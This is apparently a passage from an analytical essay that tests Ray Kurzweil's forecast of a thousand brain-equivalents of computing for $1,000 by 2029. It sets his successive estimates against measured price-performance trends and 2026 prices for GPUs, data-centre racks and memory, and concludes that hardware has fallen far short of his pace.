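In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months, rather than every year as he had assumed in 1999. He added that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which fits that pace. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book, reports that he now put the brain's computing power at 10^14 cps. That is 1/200 of his 1999 estimate and the same as Moravec's estimate from the retina. According to the review, Kurzweil still argued that if the figure proved too low, enough computing power would follow soon afterwards.

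In the 2024 Science Friday interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil gave the latest price-performance as 135 billion cps per dollar. The forecast's $1,000 was worth about $1,800 in 2023, which would buy 2.5 × 10^14 cps at that price. The 2001 formula gives more than forty times as much for 2023.

Even this data point may be generous. According to the review, the last two points on the book's chart are Google's tensor processing units, which are chips specialized for neural networks. Customers can only rent these chips, so Kurzweil had to estimate a purchase price.

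If the computing power that the forecast's $1,000 buys kept doubling every sixteen months for six more years, it would reach about 5.6 × 10^15 cps in 2029. That equals 56 brains on the 2024 estimate of the brain's capacity, but just over a quarter of a brain on the 1999 estimate. At the same pace, it would reach the original forecast's 2 × 10^19 cps in about 2045.

The table collects the versions. Dates marked "calculated" are not Kurzweil's own, but follow from his formula or, for 2024, from his doubling time.

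| Version | One brain (cps) | One brain for $1,000 | A thousand brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 | 2020 | 2029 or 2030 |
| 2001 essay, main text | 2 × 10^16 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 2001 essay, formula | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2032 (calculated) |
| 2005 appendix, functional simulation | 10^16 | 2023 | 2031 (calculated) |
| 2005 appendix, every connection in detail | 10^19 | 2031 (calculated) | 2039 (calculated) |
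| 2007 article | 10^16 | Not given | 2029 |
| 2024 book | 10^14 | By 2023 (calculated) | About 2035 (calculated) |

*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's original chart and finds that the trend has continued "essentially unabated". The card cost about $270 and had a peak of roughly 21 trillion FLOP/s, less than a seventieth of what the 2001 formula gives for that price. A gap of that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers almost twenty powers of ten, but at sixteen months per doubling it amounts to about eight years.

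In 2001 Kurzweil had stressed that the line bent upwards, but he later told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line". The change matters because the forecast depended on the faster growth of the late 1990s continuing. The reviewer fitted a straight line to the 2024 chart and got a doubling every 18.4 months. Over thirty years, that multiplies price-performance by less than a million, while doubling every year multiplies it by a billion.

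In the same interview, Kurzweil recalled estimating that matching human abilities would take about a trillion cps, and that this would happen in 2029. He had just been giving speeds per dollar, so he probably meant a trillion cps per dollar, or 10^15 cps for $1,000, which is a twenty-thousandth of the book's forecast for 2029. Darren Orf (2026), in a Popular Mechanics article reprinted by the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije, also associates a trillion operations per second with 2029, although the book gives that figure for a $1,000 computer in 2009.

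## What $1,000 of computing buys in 2026 and what 2029 would require

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so the forecast's $1,000 comes to about $2,000 in late 2026. For that sum to buy a thousand brains in 2029 at Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year, it should already buy 125 brains, or 2.5 × 10^18 calculations per second. At recent shop prices, it buys about a fortieth of one brain on Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card and perhaps a twentieth on a cheap one. Both figures are for the cards' fastest, least precise arithmetic.

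### Measured price-performance

Two research groups have measured the trend most closely. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) uses price records going back to the 1940s. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing used for AI, first measured graphics chips and later added the specialized chips in data centres. The table gives their growth rates as doubling times.

| Data | Measure | Doubling time |
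|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1940s to 2015 | Instructions per second per dollar | 18 months |
| AI Impacts, 1940s to 2015 | FLOP/s per dollar | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, about 1990 to 2015 | Either of these | 14 months |
| AI Impacts, about 2008 to 2017 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 3 to 5 years |
| Epoch AI, graphics chips up to 2021 | FLOP/s per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, leading data-centre chips | Performance per dollar, including the server | 2.6 years |
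| Epoch AI, AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | Bit-operations per second per dollar | 1.7 years |

Kurzweil wrote during the fastest stretch in these records, and even then the average was a little slower than a doubling every year.

In the newest estimate, which is based on actual sales, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divided the total peak speed of all the chips sold, across 24 models, by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. To compare chips that work at different precisions, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so one 8-bit operation counts as much as two 4-bit ones.

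Most of that growth came after mid-2024, when the rate rose from 6 percent a year to roughly 100 percent as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Kurzweil's pace still occurs, but in this series it lasted for one change of product generation.

### Why growth slowed

Kurzweil's yearly doubling depended partly on faster transistors, but those gains largely stopped within a few years of the book. Desktop processors ran at about 500 million cycles per second in early 1999 and reach about 6 billion now. Doubling every two years would have taken them past 5 trillion. Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, which limited the heat from faster switching. After that, they could barely lower it further, and faster chips ran too hot.

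Transistors have kept getting smaller, but each new generation of factory costs more, so shrinking them saves less money than it used to. Nvidia's last two flagship consumer cards, released more than two years apart, offer almost the same 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. The list price rose by 25 percent, from $1,599 for the RTX 4090 of 2022 to $1,999 for the RTX 5090 of 2025. According to Nvidia's specifications, the newer card is 27 percent faster at 32-bit arithmetic, but its chip is 23 percent larger and it uses 28 percent more power. Both chips are made with the same manufacturing process, and the newer one runs at a slightly lower clock speed.

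Lower precision and specialized circuits made up part of the shortfall. Nvidia's AI chips and recent graphics cards contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On the RTX 5090, these do 16-bit arithmetic up to four times as fast as the ordinary circuits. Dropping to 8 bits doubles the speed, and dropping to 4 doubles it again, for a total gain of up to sixteenfold. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of graphics chips grew only about 20 percent a year without such changes. Engineers can halve the precision only twice more, because that would leave one bit per number.

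### What $2,000 buys

At its list price, the RTX 5090 would fit the forecast's budget almost exactly. It performs 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 32 bits and 1.7 × 10^15 at 4 bits. But on 15 November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the lowest price at Newegg was $6,599, more than three times the list price (*Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*).

Cheaper cards have also risen in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which compares the lowest prices in ten countries, reports a 35 percent rise in three months. The entry-level RTX 5050 started at $420 in the United States. It performs roughly 2 × 10^14 4-bit operations per second, about twice as many per dollar as the flagship.

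For data-centre chips, the price of a full rack is a better guide than the price of a chip, which Epoch AI warns leaves out substantial costs such as servers. One Blackwell Ultra chip performs 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 4 bits, according to NVIDIA, and a rack holds 72 of them. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported an analysts' estimate of about $4 million per rack. The forecast's 2 × 10^19 cps would take about 19 racks and cost about $75 million.

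| Hardware and price | Precision | Operations per second for $2,000 | Brain-equivalents | Shortfall from 1,000 brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 (list price) | 32 bits | 1.05 × 10^14 | 0.005 | 190,000-fold |
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 (list price) | 4 bits | 1.7 × 10^15 | 0.08 | 12,000-fold |
| RTX 5090 at $6,599 | 32 bits | 3.2 × 10^13 | 0.0016 | 630,000-fold |
| RTX 5090 at $6,599 | 4 bits | 5.1 × 10^14 | 0.025 | 39,000-fold |
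| RTX 5050 at $420 | 4 bits | About 10^15 | 0.05 | 20,000-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra, share of a $4 million rack | 4 bits | 5.4 × 10^14 | 0.027 | 37,000-fold |

All these speeds are theoretical peaks, and the figures for the graphics cards exclude the cost of the rest of the computer. Google gets a somewhat better deal than most buyers because it designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make. Epoch AI's figure for one of them, the TPU v6e, works out to 9 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $2,000, still only 1/22,000 of what the forecast requires.

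Three more years would multiply these figures by 2.8 if price-performance doubles every two years, by 3.4 at Epoch AI's newest rate, and by 8 at Kurzweil's. Even the smallest gap in the table, which depends on a list price that shops no longer offer, would take between 13 and 14 doublings to close. Closing it in three years would require price-performance to double about every eleven weeks. At Epoch AI's rate, the gap would close in about 2050.

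Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is unlikely to change this much. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that the investment bank Bernstein expects a rack to cost $9.1 million, while Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million. Bernstein expects the rack to be 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bernstein's price is more than twice the $4 million for Blackwell Ultra, so the higher price offsets most of the gain in speed.

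### The case for counting AI chips

Kurzweil's defenders can fairly object to the 32-bit rows in the table, because he forecast neural-connection calculations, which are very similar to multiplying 4-bit numbers on a chip. Nvidia also lists a speed of 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the RTX 5090, twice the normal 4-bit figure, for neural networks with enough connections set to zero that the chip can skip half the work.

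The defenders can also point to the long-run trend. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept adding newer chips to Kurzweil's chart. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* uses its own update of the chart to argue that doubling times of two to three years are a poor basis for forecasts.

The defenders are right that growth has stayed exponential. Kurzweil's neural-net chips of 1997 performed 10^9 neural-connection calculations per second for $1,000. The same sum, adjusted for inflation, now buys about 5 × 10^14 4-bit operations per second on an RTX 5090 at its November price. That is 19 doublings in 29 years, or one every 18 months. But Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year would have produced 29, and so about a thousand times as much computing for the same money. The comparison also slightly overstates the growth, because chip makers count a multiplication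 and an addition as two operations, while one neural-connection calculation needs both.

The forecast could still come true if a brain performs far less computation than Kurzweil thought. If the 4-bit speed available at the RTX 5090's list price doubles every two years, $2,000 will buy 4.7 × 10^15 operations per second in 2029. That would equal a thousand brains only if each brain needed no more than about 5 × 10^12, which is less than a four-thousandth of Kurzweil's 1999 estimate and half the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range. At the November price, the limit falls to 1.4 × 10^12.

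With the list price, the doubled speed from skipping zeros, and a doubling every year, the limit rises to 2.7 × 10^13. That is within Carlsmith's range, so the forecast isn't strictly impossible. But the limit is only about a quarter of the 10^14 that Kurzweil used in 2024.

### Memory

Memory is further behind than arithmetic. Kurzweil estimated one brain's memory at 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 3,900 cards.

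In June 2026, according to 卜, Bernstein put the price of HBM4, the fast memory that Nvidia mounts beside its newest AI chips, at about $16.60 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory for one brain costs about $2.1 million, so $2,000 buys a thousandth of it, or about a millionth of the memory for a thousand brains. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper, but even at its mid-2025 price of roughly $3 per gigabyte, before the worst of the shortage, one brain's worth would cost $375,000.

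Memory speed is also a problem. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes per second. At Kurzweil's ten bits per connection, that is 1.4 × 10^12 connections per second, less than a thousandth of the card's peak rate of 4-bit operations. AI companies get closer to the peak by running many users' requests through the same network together, so that each number read from memory is used for all of them. A thousand different brains would have no connections in common, so a simulation of them would run at something like the slower rate. This weakens the defenders' case considerably, because a chip can reach the 4-bit speeds they want to count only when it can reuse what it reads.

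Demand from AI data centres has pushed up memory prices, and they are still rising. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, describes a forecast by the market research firm IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for working memory and flash storage. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, a few months before 2029, Kurzweil's target year. Other industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

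Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost about $53 per gigabyte in 2027, which would more than triple the cost of one brain's memory. Expensive memory also makes arithmetic more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

### What the shortfall means for machine intelligence

AI has still advanced quickly, mainly because companies spent far more than $1,000. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If cheaper computation accounted for a factor of 1.5, as in the 2023 to 2025 data, the remaining factor of more than 3 came from using more chips and running them for longer.

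Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware costs doubled annually. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only about a quarter each year. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold each year, so better hardware raised computing power per watt by only about a third a year.

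Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its annual rate of spending therefore rose about 90-fold. Over the same period, growth of 49 percent a year in computing per dollar would have made each dollar buy only three or four times as much.

Software also improved much faster than Kurzweil assumed when he estimated that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Cheaper hardware explains a small part of that drop, and more efficient algorithms and competition between sellers explain much of the rest. Because better algorithms let the same amount of computation do more each year,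 brain-equivalents are a poor measure of what a machine can do.

The price forecast matters more for how many capable machines there can be and who can own them. Kurzweil forecast a billion computers in 2029, each with the capacity of a thousand brains. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once using the leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. An agent is not equivalent to a brain. Agents using the leading models run mostly in data centres, and people rent them instead of owning the hardware.
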